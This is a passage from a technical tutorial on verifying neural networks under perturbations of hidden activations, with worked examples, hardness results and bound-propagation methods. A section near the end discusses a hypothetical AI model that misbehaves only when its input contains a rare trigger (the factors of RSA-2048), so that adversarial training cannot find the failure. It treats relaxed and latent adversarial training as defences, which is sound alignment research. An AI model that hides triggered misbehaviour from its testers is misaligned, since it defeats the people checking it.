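# Verifying neural networks under hidden-activation perturbations, with exact and sampled activation ranges

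## What does a robustness verifier prove?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically instead of testing them. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set. The most studied requirement is robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. A less common variant applies the change inside the network, to the numbers that one of its middle layers passes to the next layer.

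Testing cannot settle such questions, because the set of allowed changes is infinite and the harmful ones may be rare. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small image classifier with projected gradient descent, a standard search for harmful perturbations, using 200 steps and ten random restarts. Under the worst perturbation the attack found, the classifier still labelled a handwritten eight as an eight. An exhaustive search over perturbations of the same size found one that made the classifier label it as a two.

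### The network and the property

A feedforward network is a composition of layers. Layer $i$ takes the vector $\hat z^{(i-1)}$ from the layer before it, applies a linear map with learned weights and biases, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each component:

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\hat z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad \hat z^{(i)} = \sigma(z^{(i)}), \qquad \hat z^{(0)} = x.$$

Each neuron has a pre-activation, which is its component of $z^{(i)}$, and a post-activation, which is its component of $\hat z^{(i)}$. The last layer usually omits $\sigma$. Layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the values of their neurons are hidden activations. The verification literature mostly assumes that $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive values unchanged (the neuron is active) and replaces negative ones with zero (the neuron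 is inactive).

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, one for each class:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i), \quad o_0 = a_1 + a_2 + 0.5, \quad o_1 = 2a_1 - a_2 - 1.$$

At the input $(0.3, 0.4)$ the pre-activations are $0.7$ and $-0.1$, the post-activations are $0.7$ and $0$, and the outputs are $1.2$ and $0.4$. The network predicts the class with the larger output, which is class 0. It is robust at this input if it still predicts class 0 when each coordinate changes by up to 0.3, for every such change.

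In general form, the allowed inputs make up a perturbation set $C$, most often all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some $x_0$ in every coordinate. A margin function $f$ then turns the requirement into a single number that must be positive. For a classifier, $f$ is the output for the correct class minus the output for some other class, with one such margin for each wrong class. The verifier has to show that

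$$f(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \min_{x \in C} f(x) > 0.$$

In the small network, $C$ is the square $0 \le x_1 \le 0.6$, $0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.7$, and the margin is $f = o_0 - o_1 = 1.5 - a_1 + 2a_2$. The minimum of $f$ over $C$ is $0.2$, at the corner $(0.6, 0.7)$, so the network is robust on $C$.

Such a result is local and covers only the neighbourhood of one input. A verifier can prove broader statements when inequalities can describe the relevant inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. They could prove, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Nobody knows how to describe the set of all images of a pedestrian with inequalities,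 so vision researchers mostly verify networks on neighbourhoods of test images.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample, or answer "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as always being able to trust the verifier's "yes". A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound but useless. Still, unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it casts doubt on every property the verifier has reported as proved, while incompleteness only leaves some questions unanswered.

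Even a sound verifier proves something about a mathematical model of the network, and the deployed program may compute slightly different numbers because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks built to exploit this difference. They include a handwritten-digit classifier with added detectors that switch its behaviour according to the machine's numerical precision. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. State-of-the-art verifiers failed to cover all the ways such networks can execute. These networks have to be built deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about how often ordinary networks behave differently from what was proved about them. It does show that "sound" normally means sound with respect to the arithmetic that the verifier models.

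### Why exact answers are expensive

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is linear, and a linear program finds its minimum quickly. In the small network, $z_1$ is positive everywhere in $C$, so only the ReLU on $z_2$ is undecided. Where $z_2 \le 0$, the margin is $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$, with minimum $0.2$. Where $z_2 \ge 0$, it is $1.5 + x_1 - 3x_2$, with minimum $0.3$. The minimum over $C$ is therefore $0.2$. With $n$ undecided neurons, there can be $2^n$ cases. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search smaller by an order of magnitude or more, but no known method avoids the exponential worst case.

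There is good reason to think that no efficient algorithm exists for this problem. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Nobody has an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, and one would make every other problem in the class NP efficiently solvable too. The translation requires every input to be close to 0 or 1, standing for false and true, but the part of the network meant to enforce this also accepts every value in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired this error in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

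For each input $x$ between 0 and 1, the repaired network adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$, which reaches $\tfrac12$ only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. For each clause, it subtracts another ReLU whose value is zero exactly when the clause is satisfied. With $n$ variables, the output can reach $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. An efficient method for deciding whether this output is reachable would therefore solve 3-SAT, even though the network has only one hidden layer and one output. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a bad input exists. A proof of robustness shows that the answer is no, and a fast complete verifier would have to handle both the yes and no cases.

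Exact verification remains hard even for networks with few inputs. A network with $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs can have on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible exact method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

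### Enclosing the outputs

Most verifiers that scale therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains every possible output, instead of the exact set of outputs. If every point in the enclosure is safe, every real output is safe too. If some point is unsafe, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may never produce that point. The method is sound because its only possible error is failing to verify a network that is safe.

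The enclosure that takes the least computation is a box, with one interval for each neuron. On the small network, interval arithmetic gives $a_1 \in [0.1, 1.3]$ and $a_2 \in [0, 0.5]$, and from these $o_0 \in [0.6, 2.3]$ and $o_1 \in [-1.3, 1.6]$. The output intervals overlap and allow a margin as low as $-1$, so comparing them proves nothing. The margin cannot actually reach $-1$, because $o_0$ is smallest when $a_1 = 0.1$ and $o_1$ is largest when $a_1 = 1.3$. Singh and colleagues use a zonotope, a shape that represents how neurons vary together, and obtain a lower bound of $0.11$ on the margin. Gowal and colleagues use a fix in training that takes less computation. They write the margin directly in terms of the last hidden layer before bounding it. The box then gives a lower bound of $1.5 - 1.3 + 2 \cdot 0 = 0.2$, which happens to be the exact minimum.

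Interval bounds are usually looser in larger networks, because the slack grows from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) shows this even in a toy network with two hidden layers, where the true output range is $-33$ to $18.89$ but the interval bounds are $-56$ to $32$.

When an enclosure is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into parts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the usual procedure, branch and bound. The verifier splits the input set, or splits on an unstable neuron (one whose pre-activation can be positive or negative over the input set), and computes new bounds for each part. It repeats this until every part is proved or one yields a counterexample. This can restore completeness, but it can take exponential time in the worst case. Xu and colleagues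 point out that the method must also recognise combinations of splits that no input can satisfy, a condition that earlier work had tended to overlook.

### Cutting the network at a hidden layer

Any network can be cut after layer $k$. The head $h$ is everything up to the cut and maps an input to a vector of hidden activations; the tail $t$ is everything after it, including the margin. Then $f(x) = t(h(x))$. The hidden-layer problem drops the head and asks about the tail alone:

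$$t(a) > 0 \ \text{ for every } a \in S,$$

where $S$ is now a set of activation vectors. One has to say whether the cut falls before or after the nonlinearity, since the same box means different things for pre-activations and post-activations.

With the cut after the ReLUs, the small network has the head $h(x) = (a_1, a_2)$ and the tail $t(a) = 1.5 - a_1 + 2a_2$. If $S$ is the box $[0.1, 1.3] \times [0, 0.5]$, the tail's minimum is $0.2$, so the property holds on all of $S$. This box is larger than the reachable set, which is the set of activation vectors that inputs in $C$ produce. For example, the box contains $(1.3, 0.5)$, but $a_1 = 1.3$ occurs only at the input $(0.6, 0.7)$, where $a_2 = 0$. $S$ can also be chosen without an input set, for example as a ball around one activation vector, to test how much disturbance at that layer the rest of the network tolerates.

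Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, cut the network for practical reasons. They wanted to check a network developed by Audi that maps camera images to a car's next waypoint. Networks of this type can take millions of pixels as input, and a condition such as "the road bends sharply to the right" has no usable description in terms of pixels. Layers near the output have far fewer neurons, and a small classifier attached there can stand in for the condition. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes verifying the tail as substantially simpler than verifying the full network, because it leaves out the high-dimensional input and all the early layers. But even a tail with one hidden layer can be NP-hard to verify, and the number of inputs $d$ in the hardness results becomes the width of layer $k$, which in some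 networks is not small.

### Two uses of an activation range

An activation range is an interval $[l, u]$ claimed to contain a neuron's value for every allowed input. Verification uses these ranges in two places, which are easy to confuse because the numbers look the same.

A range can describe the perturbation set $S$. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose values on the training images run from $-0.1$ to $0.6$. That interval becomes one side of $S$, and the verifier treats every value in it as possible. The resulting theorem describes how the tail behaves on inputs in $S$.

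An activation range can also serve as an intermediate bound inside the verifier, in which case the perturbation is still applied to the input and the theorem is about $C$. Verifiers based on linear bound propagation replace each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. The upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range. Marzari and colleagues estimate these ranges from random inputs in $C$, which gives tighter lines but makes the guarantee probabilistic.

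Suppose the requirement on the small network is $a_2 < 0.4$, with margin $0.4 - a_2$. This requirement is false because the input $(0.6, 0.1)$ lies in $C$ and gives $a_2 = 0.5$. Now suppose a sample of inputs misses that corner, so the recorded range of $z_2$ is $[-0.7, 0.3]$ instead of the correct $[-0.7, 0.5]$. If the verifier uses the recorded range as a perturbation set after the ReLU, the range becomes $a_2 \in [0, 0.3]$, where the margin is at least $0.1$. If it uses the recorded range as an intermediate bound, the upper line is $0.3(z_2 + 0.7)$. This line is at most $0.36$ over $C$, so the verifier computes a smallest margin of $0.04$.

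When the range is used as the perturbation set, the error makes that set too small. The theorem proved about the set is still true, but it does not cover the input $(0.6, 0.1)$. If the range is used as an intermediate bound instead, the error makes the proof unsound, and the verifier reports the property as proved for all of $C$ even though it is false there.

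## What does a proof about a hidden layer say about real inputs?

When the perturbation set $S$ lies in a hidden layer, the verifier proves a theorem about the activation vectors in $S$. Whether that theorem implies anything about real inputs depends on how $S$ relates to the reachable set $h(C)$.

### When a proof about the tail carries over

Suppose that $S$ contains the whole reachable set and that the tail is safe everywhere in $S$:

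$$h(C) \subseteq S, \qquad t(a) > 0 \ \text{ for every } a \in S.$$

Then the whole network is safe on $C$. For any input $x$ in $C$, the activation vector $h(x)$ lies in $S$ by the first condition, so $f(x) = t(h(x)) > 0$ by the second. The argument works for any shape of $S$ and any kind of head, and $S$ may be much larger than the reachable set. But $h(x)$ must lie in $S$ for every input $x$ in $C$, and proving this is itself a verification problem about the head.

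The network can be safe on $C$ even if the tail is unsafe somewhere in $S$, because there may be no allowed input that produces the unsafe activation vector. In the small network from the previous section, suppose the output $o_0 = a_1 + a_2 + 0.5$ must stay below 2. Over the box $[0.1, 1.3] \times [0, 0.5]$, this output reaches 2.3 at the vector $(1.3, 0.5)$, so a verifier that starts from the box reports a counterexample. But no input in $C$ produces that vector, as we saw, and $o_0$ never exceeds 1.8 over $C$, so the requirement holds.

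One can check whether any allowed input produces a given counterexample. With two neurons this takes a line of algebra, but for a deep head it is the kind of reachability question that Sälzer and Lange showed to be NP-hard. Ruling out one vector also helps little if nearby vectors violate the requirement too. Tightening $S$ is more useful. In the example, $a_1 + a_2 \le 1.3$ for every input in $C$, and adding this inequality to the box is enough to prove the requirement.

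$S$ can also be too small, like the sampled range $a_2 \in [0, 0.3]$ in the previous section. A proof over that range provides no evidence about inputs with $x_1 - x_2 > 0.3$, which form a triangle in one corner of $C$ and make up 1/18 of its area. Omitting them may be tolerable if inputs arrive at random, but not if an adversary chooses them.

### From a hidden radius to an input radius

Often $S$ is a ball around the activation vector of one input $x_0$. To turn its radius into an input radius, we need to know how much the head can magnify a change. The head is $L$-Lipschitz if

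$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all the inputs concerned. Suppose the tail is safe at every vector within distance $r$ of $h(x_0)$. If $\|x - x_0\| \le r/L$, then $\|h(x) - h(x_0)\| \le L \cdot r/L = r$, so $h(x)$ lies in the safe ball. Safety within $r$ at the hidden layer therefore gives safety within $r/L$ at the input. This pull-back rule is the containment argument again, with a ball of radius $r/L$ as $C$ and a ball of radius $r$ as $S$.

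The rule can greatly underestimate the safe input radius. At $x_0 = (0.3, 0.4)$, the small network has the activation vector $(0.7, 0)$ and the margin $1.5 - a_1 + 2a_2 = 0.8$. We measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Changing both inputs by $\varepsilon$ can change $x_1 + x_2$ by $2\varepsilon$, so $L = 2$. Within distance $r$ of $(0.7, 0)$, the margin can fall by $r$ through $a_1$ and by $2r$ through $a_2$. The tail is therefore safe for $r$ below about 0.27, and the rule gives an input radius of about 0.13. The true radius is 0.4. The whole gap comes from allowing negative values of $a_2$, which a ReLU never outputs. If we exclude them, the hidden radius is 0.8 and the rule gives the true input radius, 0.4.

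In a deep head, it is usually hard to find a tight Lipschitz constant $L$. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives a valid constant, but the product tends to grow quickly with depth. An estimate from sampled inputs is typically smaller and gives larger radii, but it doesn't prove that those radii hold.

A recent certificate for image classifiers depends on exactly this step. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use a pretrained encoder as the head. In its output space, known as the latent space, they fit one Gaussian distribution to each class $i$, with mean $\mu_i$, covariance $\Sigma_i$ and prior probability $\pi_i$. The tail gives each latent vector $z$ the class with the highest score

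$$-(z - \mu_i)^{T}\Sigma_i^{-1}(z - \mu_i) - \log\det\Sigma_i + 2\log\pi_i.$$

The difference between two such scores is quadratic in $z$, which limits how fast the winning class can lose its lead. If the lead is $m$, then at distance $\rho$ it is still at least $m - 2c\rho - \kappa\rho^2$. Here $2c$ is the steepest slope of the lead over any rival class, and $\kappa \ge 0$ bounds its downward curvature, which comes from differences between the covariances. Setting this expression to zero gives the latent radius

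$$r = \frac{m}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + \kappa m}},$$

and dividing by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant gives the input radius. (The theorem as printed multiplies only the square root by that constant. If the constant is above 1, this gives a larger radius than the pull-back rule justifies, and it is probably a typesetting slip.)

The latent radius holds whether or not the data are Gaussian, because it follows from the scores alone. The quality of the fit affects certified accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier gets right with a large enough radius. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the true latent distribution has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\delta$ from the fitted mixture, certified accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ lower than it would be under the mixture. For a divergence of 0.02, this bound is ten percentage points.

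On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they report a certified accuracy of 78.2% at an input radius of 0.5, against 60.2% for the best earlier method they list. On ImageNet at radius 1, they report 45.7%, below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. However, they estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, a statistical method that extrapolates from sampled gradients and can give too low a value. The latent radii are proved, but the input radii, and therefore the accuracies above, are guaranteed only if that estimate is not too low.

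### Images that pixels cannot specify

People accept these complications partly because the inputs they care about often have no usable description, as with the driving network that Cheng and colleagues verified from a late layer. Another approach is to put a generative model in front of the network, so that a few latent variables replace the pixels as input. In the joined network, the generator is the head and the image is a hidden layer. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce. It covers real images only if the generator can produce them.

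Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The images have only 8 by 16 pixels, but nobody can write down which of all possible images that size look like a runway. The team therefore used 10,000 images from a flight simulator to train a generator that turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables into a runway image. Joining the generator to the controller produced a network with four inputs instead of 128. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They found that if the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds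 and stays there.

This guarantee applies to generated images. To measure the gap, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. They did not expect exact matches, so the set of generated images does not strictly contain the training images. The distances are still useful for comparing generators. One generator, trained differently, left out large parts of the centreline markings, and a proof based on it would have been just as correct but much less useful. One could also verify the controller on a neighbourhood around every generated image, wide enough to include the real ones. The team left this to future work, and the width would still depend on the images they had.

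Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, construct the latent set from data. They use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers, called a latent vector, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from them. For each range of steering actions, they sample latent vectors that go with those actions, keep those within two standard deviations of the mean, and take their convex hull. They verify the decoder and the driving controller together over this hull.

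Parameshwaran and Wang describe the hull as an under-approximation and enlarge it slightly to allow for edge cases. It may also contain vectors between the samples that correspond to no realistic image, so the set can be too small in some directions and too large in others. Another gap is that the controller in the proof receives a reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the camera image $x$. They assume that the controller's outputs on the two differ by at most some $\varepsilon$, and aim for an $\varepsilon$ of about 1% of the output's size. Under that assumption, a proof that the output on $\hat x$ stays at least $\varepsilon$ inside the safe range carries over to $x$. But they can measure $\varepsilon$ only on images they have.

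Joining the networks also used to be a technical problem. Generators often end in a sigmoid or tanh function, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) names this as the main obstacle to verifying a classifier behind a generative model, since most verification research assumed piecewise-linear networks. The aircraft team avoided the problem by training a ReLU network to imitate their original generator. The obstacle is smaller now that the verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in VNN-COMP 2026, supports both functions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

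### Sentences and their embeddings

A small change to text is hard to define because sentences are discrete. Researchers therefore perturb an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from a word or a sentence. The embedding model is the head, and the verifier checks only the classifier that follows it.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, studied how useful such proofs are for two classifiers that could act as safety filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. They use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it is supposed to represent. To measure this gap, they generated thousands of variants of the training sentences by adding typos, changing words and, for the medical queries, rewriting whole sentences. They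 then counted how many variants fell inside the boxes they were trying to verify. The table gives their results for an ordinarily trained classifier and the ERAN verifier.

| Boxes in embedding space | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: boxes proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.005 of a sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
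| Within 0.05 of a sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Around a sentence and some of its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences besides the one at the centre. Only ten of 11,209 variants of medical queries fell inside. Reporting only the 97.86% would badly mislead readers about how many real queries the proofs cover.

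Boxes fitted around a sentence and its variants do better. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the test variants include the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes. Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifiers to resist perturbations within such boxes and switched to Marabou, a complete verifier. They could then verify 45.12% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.24% for medical queries.

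A box can also contain sentences that should not be there. A language model rephrased a question about whether the chatbot is human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has a different meaning. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the classifier provably gives it the wrong label, and the proof is still valid because the error is in the specification. Such cases were rare in the experiments. At most 101 of 40,270 variants from the opposite class fell into verified boxes for robot questions, and none did for medical queries. The count for robot questions was low partly because the team had verified only about a fifth of those boxes in that experiment.

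The method for generating variants is a bigger worry. One human annotator judged that 20% of a sample of the language model's rephrasings of robot questions had changed the correct label, and another judged that 24% had, although they often disagreed about which ones. A box drawn around such rephrasings includes some with the wrong meaning.

Single words raise similar problems. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports that when training makes the embedding space more compact, the radius a verifier can prove shrinks too, and related words can end up outside that radius. For models that embed images and text in a shared space, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) confines each change of meaning to a subspace and certifies predictions there. This assumes that the angle between an embedding and a concept's embedding measures how strongly the concept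 is present.

Boxes around sentence embeddings are now a standard test for verifiers. One such benchmark, safeNLP, was part of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. A tool earns ten points for each property it proves, whether the box contains many plausible sentences or only one. The scores are a fair way to compare verifiers, but they don't measure how well the language system is protected.

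### Noise and faults inside the system

In all these cases, a counterexample that no input produces is a false alarm unless something other than the input can change the activations.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, study a system that is physically split at a hidden layer. An encoder network in the transmitter compresses an image into a short feature vector $z$, which travels by radio to a decoder and a classifier in the receiver. An attacker can add noise $n$ to the signal, so the receiver gets $z + n + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is ordinary channel noise. Because the attacker changes the signal directly, the received vector matters even if no image would produce it.

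Le and colleagues decide how large $n$ can be by modeling the attacker as a neural network that generates noise under a power limit, then computing guaranteed bounds on its output. They then verify the whole chain, including a perturbation of the original image such as blur. They prove 263 of 600 properties. They prove about half of the properties when the feature vector has 16 numbers, and almost none when it has 64. The proofs hold for any noise within the bounds, but they don't cover an attacker who ignores the power limit.

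Hardware faults are a related case. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and attackers can use this to corrupt a network's stored weights. If the weight $w_{jk}$ changes to $w'_{jk}$, the pre-activation of neuron $j$ changes by $(w'_{jk} - w_{jk})\,\hat z_k$, where $\hat z_k$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. The fault therefore acts like a perturbation of one neuron, with a size that depends on the input.

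Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, verify that no bit flip can cause a bad output over a given set of inputs. Their tool, BFAVerifier, works on quantized networks, which store weights as small integers. In their worked example, the four bits 1111 represent the weight $-1$. Flipping one bit turns it into 7, $-5$, $-3$ or $-2$, and the flip to 7 changes the example network's classification.

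Testing every flip separately would mean verifying a new network for each bit of each weight. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the weight with an interval containing all its possible values and propagate that through the network, which makes the analysis sound. But the interval from $-5$ to 7 also includes many values that no single flip produces, so the analysis may fail to prove a safe network safe. The tool splits the interval to reduce this imprecision. If the result is still "unknown", it passes an exact version of the problem to an optimisation solver, which makes the method complete. On networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, the interval analysis was up to 30 times faster than checking the flips one by one.

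Researchers also change activations on purpose, for example by patching values into a network to test a claim about one of its circuits. These altered activations may not be ones that any input can produce either.

### Failures that nobody can trigger

The last reason for working inside the network is that a harmful input may exist but be practically impossible to construct. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but nobody knew how to find them. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them, would never find such an input, but somebody might publish the factors after the model is in use.

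Christiano's proposal was to make the adversary's task easier. Instead of a complete input, it only has to supply a pseudo-input, which is a description that an input could satisfy, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if so. Evan Hubinger developed this idea in 2019 under the name relaxed adversarial training. If $\alpha(x)$ means that input $x$ fits the description, Hubinger's penalty is

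$$P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour on } x \mid \alpha(x)),$$

where $x$ is an input that the model meets in deployment. A more capable version of the model, which can inspect the original, estimates both probabilities.

A set $S$ of hidden activations can serve as such a description, with $\alpha(x)$ meaning that $h(x)$ lies in $S$. A verifier can then examine the tail without an example of $x$. If $S$ contains the activation vector that the factors of RSA-2048 would produce, and the tail is safe on $S$, the containment argument covers that input even though nobody can write it down. Latent adversarial training uses the same relaxation but searches the activations for failures instead of proving that there are none. However, it is hard to know whether $S$ contains the right vector. If we fit $S$ to the activations of ordinary inputs, it could easily miss the unusual one that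 matters.

Making $S$ very large does not solve the problem, because the requirement may then be too strict. If the relaxed adversary can choose any description, it can choose "an input that makes the model want to cause harm", and no model can pass that test. Similarly, if the tail can produce a forbidden output at all, some activation vector produces it. The small network is safe on $C$, yet its margin is negative at $(2, 0)$. Requiring a positive margin at every activation vector would rule out any tail that can ever choose class 1. A model trained to meet such a requirement might lose useful abilities to avoid failures that could never occur.

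Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions the adversary may use. Hubinger's first factor does this more gradually, since a description that almost no real input fits adds almost nothing to the penalty. A worst-case proof doesn't weight vectors by likelihood, so it fails if $S$ contains even one unsafe vector, however unlikely. Impossible cases can be excluded only by leaving them out of $S$, which risks leaving out some real ones too.

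## How are bounds propagated from a hidden layer to the output?

To verify the tail over a set $S$ of activation vectors at layer $k$, a verifier treats the vector $v = \hat z^{(k)}$ as the tail's input. Let $N$ be the last layer, with the margin merged into it, so that the tail's output $t(v)$ is a single number.

The available methods trade cost against precision, as Singh and colleagues describe for verifiers in general. A tail with two hidden values is enough to see the difference. Let $a$ lie anywhere in $[0,2]$ and $b$ anywhere in $[3,5]$, and let the tail compute

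$$t = 2a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4a - 2b).$$

Where $4a - 2b \le 0$, the output is $2a + b$, which is smallest at $(0,3)$. Where $4a - 2b \ge 0$, it is $-6a + 5b$, which is smallest at $(2,3)$. Both points give 3, so the true minimum is 3. The output is therefore always positive, but not every method can prove this.

### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation pushes a box forward through the tail, one layer at a time. For an affine layer, Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by its midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$. If the activations entering layer $i$ have midpoints $\hat\mu^{(i-1)}$ and half-widths $\hat r^{(i-1)}$, the pre-activations have

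$$\mu^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\hat\mu^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(i)} = |W^{(i)}|\,\hat r^{(i-1)},$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The interval for neuron $j$ runs from $\mu_j - r_j$ to $\mu_j + r_j$. Since ReLU never decreases, it turns an interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. If $S$ is not a box, the verifier first has to enclose it in one. The whole computation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the layers.

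In the example, the midpoints are 1 and 4, and both half-widths are 1. The pre-activation $z = 4a - 2b$ has midpoint $4 - 8 = -4$ and half-width $4 + 2 = 6$, so its range is $[-10, 2]$. After the ReLU the range is $[0,2]$. The lower bound on the output is therefore

$$2\cdot 0 + 3 - 2\cdot 2 = -1,$$

and the verifier cannot prove that the output is positive.

The ranges of $a$, $b$ and the ReLU are all exact, so the error comes from treating them as independent. The value $-1$ requires $a = 0$ in the first term and a ReLU output of 2, but the ReLU reaches 2 only at $a = 2$, $b = 3$, where the first term is 4. Merging the margin into the last layer fixed the interval bound on the small network earlier, but it does not help here because we have already done it.

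Training can make interval bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers for this purpose and then checked them with an exact solver. On handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, 8.05% of test images were misclassified or not provably robust, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. This doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without retraining it.

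### Backward linear propagation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it bounds the output from below by a linear function of that layer's neurons, so the verifier doesn't have to treat the neurons as independent.

The method needs intermediate bounds $l \le z \le u$ for every pre-activation in the tail. As we saw earlier, two lines then enclose each unstable ReLU:

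$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; s\,(z - l), \qquad s = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. A stable neuron needs no approximation because its ReLU is a line, with slope 1 if the neuron is always active and slope 0 if it is always inactive.

The recursion begins with an equality, $t = W^{(N)}\hat z^{(N-1)} + b^{(N)}$. Suppose it has reached layer $i$ with the bound

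$$t \ge \Lambda^{(i)}\hat z^{(i)} + d^{(i)},$$

where $\Lambda^{(i)}$ is a row of coefficients, one for each neuron. The next step replaces each ReLU in the layer with one of its two lines, and the sign of the coefficient determines which. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets the lower line. A neuron with a negative coefficient gets the upper line, because subtracting a larger quantity gives a smaller result.

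Let $D^{(i)}$ be the diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes and $c^{(i)}$ the vector of intercepts, which are 0 for lower lines and $-sl$ for upper lines. Substituting $z^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\hat z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}$ gives a bound in terms of the previous layer:

$$\Lambda^{(i-1)} = \Lambda^{(i)}D^{(i)}W^{(i)}, \qquad d^{(i-1)} = d^{(i)} + \Lambda^{(i)}\big(D^{(i)}b^{(i)} + c^{(i)}\big).$$

The recursion continues to layer 0 for an input perturbation but stops at layer $k$ for a hidden perturbation, giving the bound $t(v) \ge \Lambda^{(k)}v + d^{(k)}$ for every $v$ in $S$. If the cut lies before the ReLUs of layer $k$, the verifier also replaces those ReLUs, using ranges taken from $S$, and stops before applying $W^{(k)}$.

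In the example, the ReLU has coefficient $-2$, so it gets the upper line. With $l = -10$ and $u = 2$, the slope is $2/12 = 1/6$, and

$$t \;\ge\; 2a + b - 2\cdot\tfrac16(4a - 2b + 10) \;=\; \tfrac23 a + \tfrac53 b - \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

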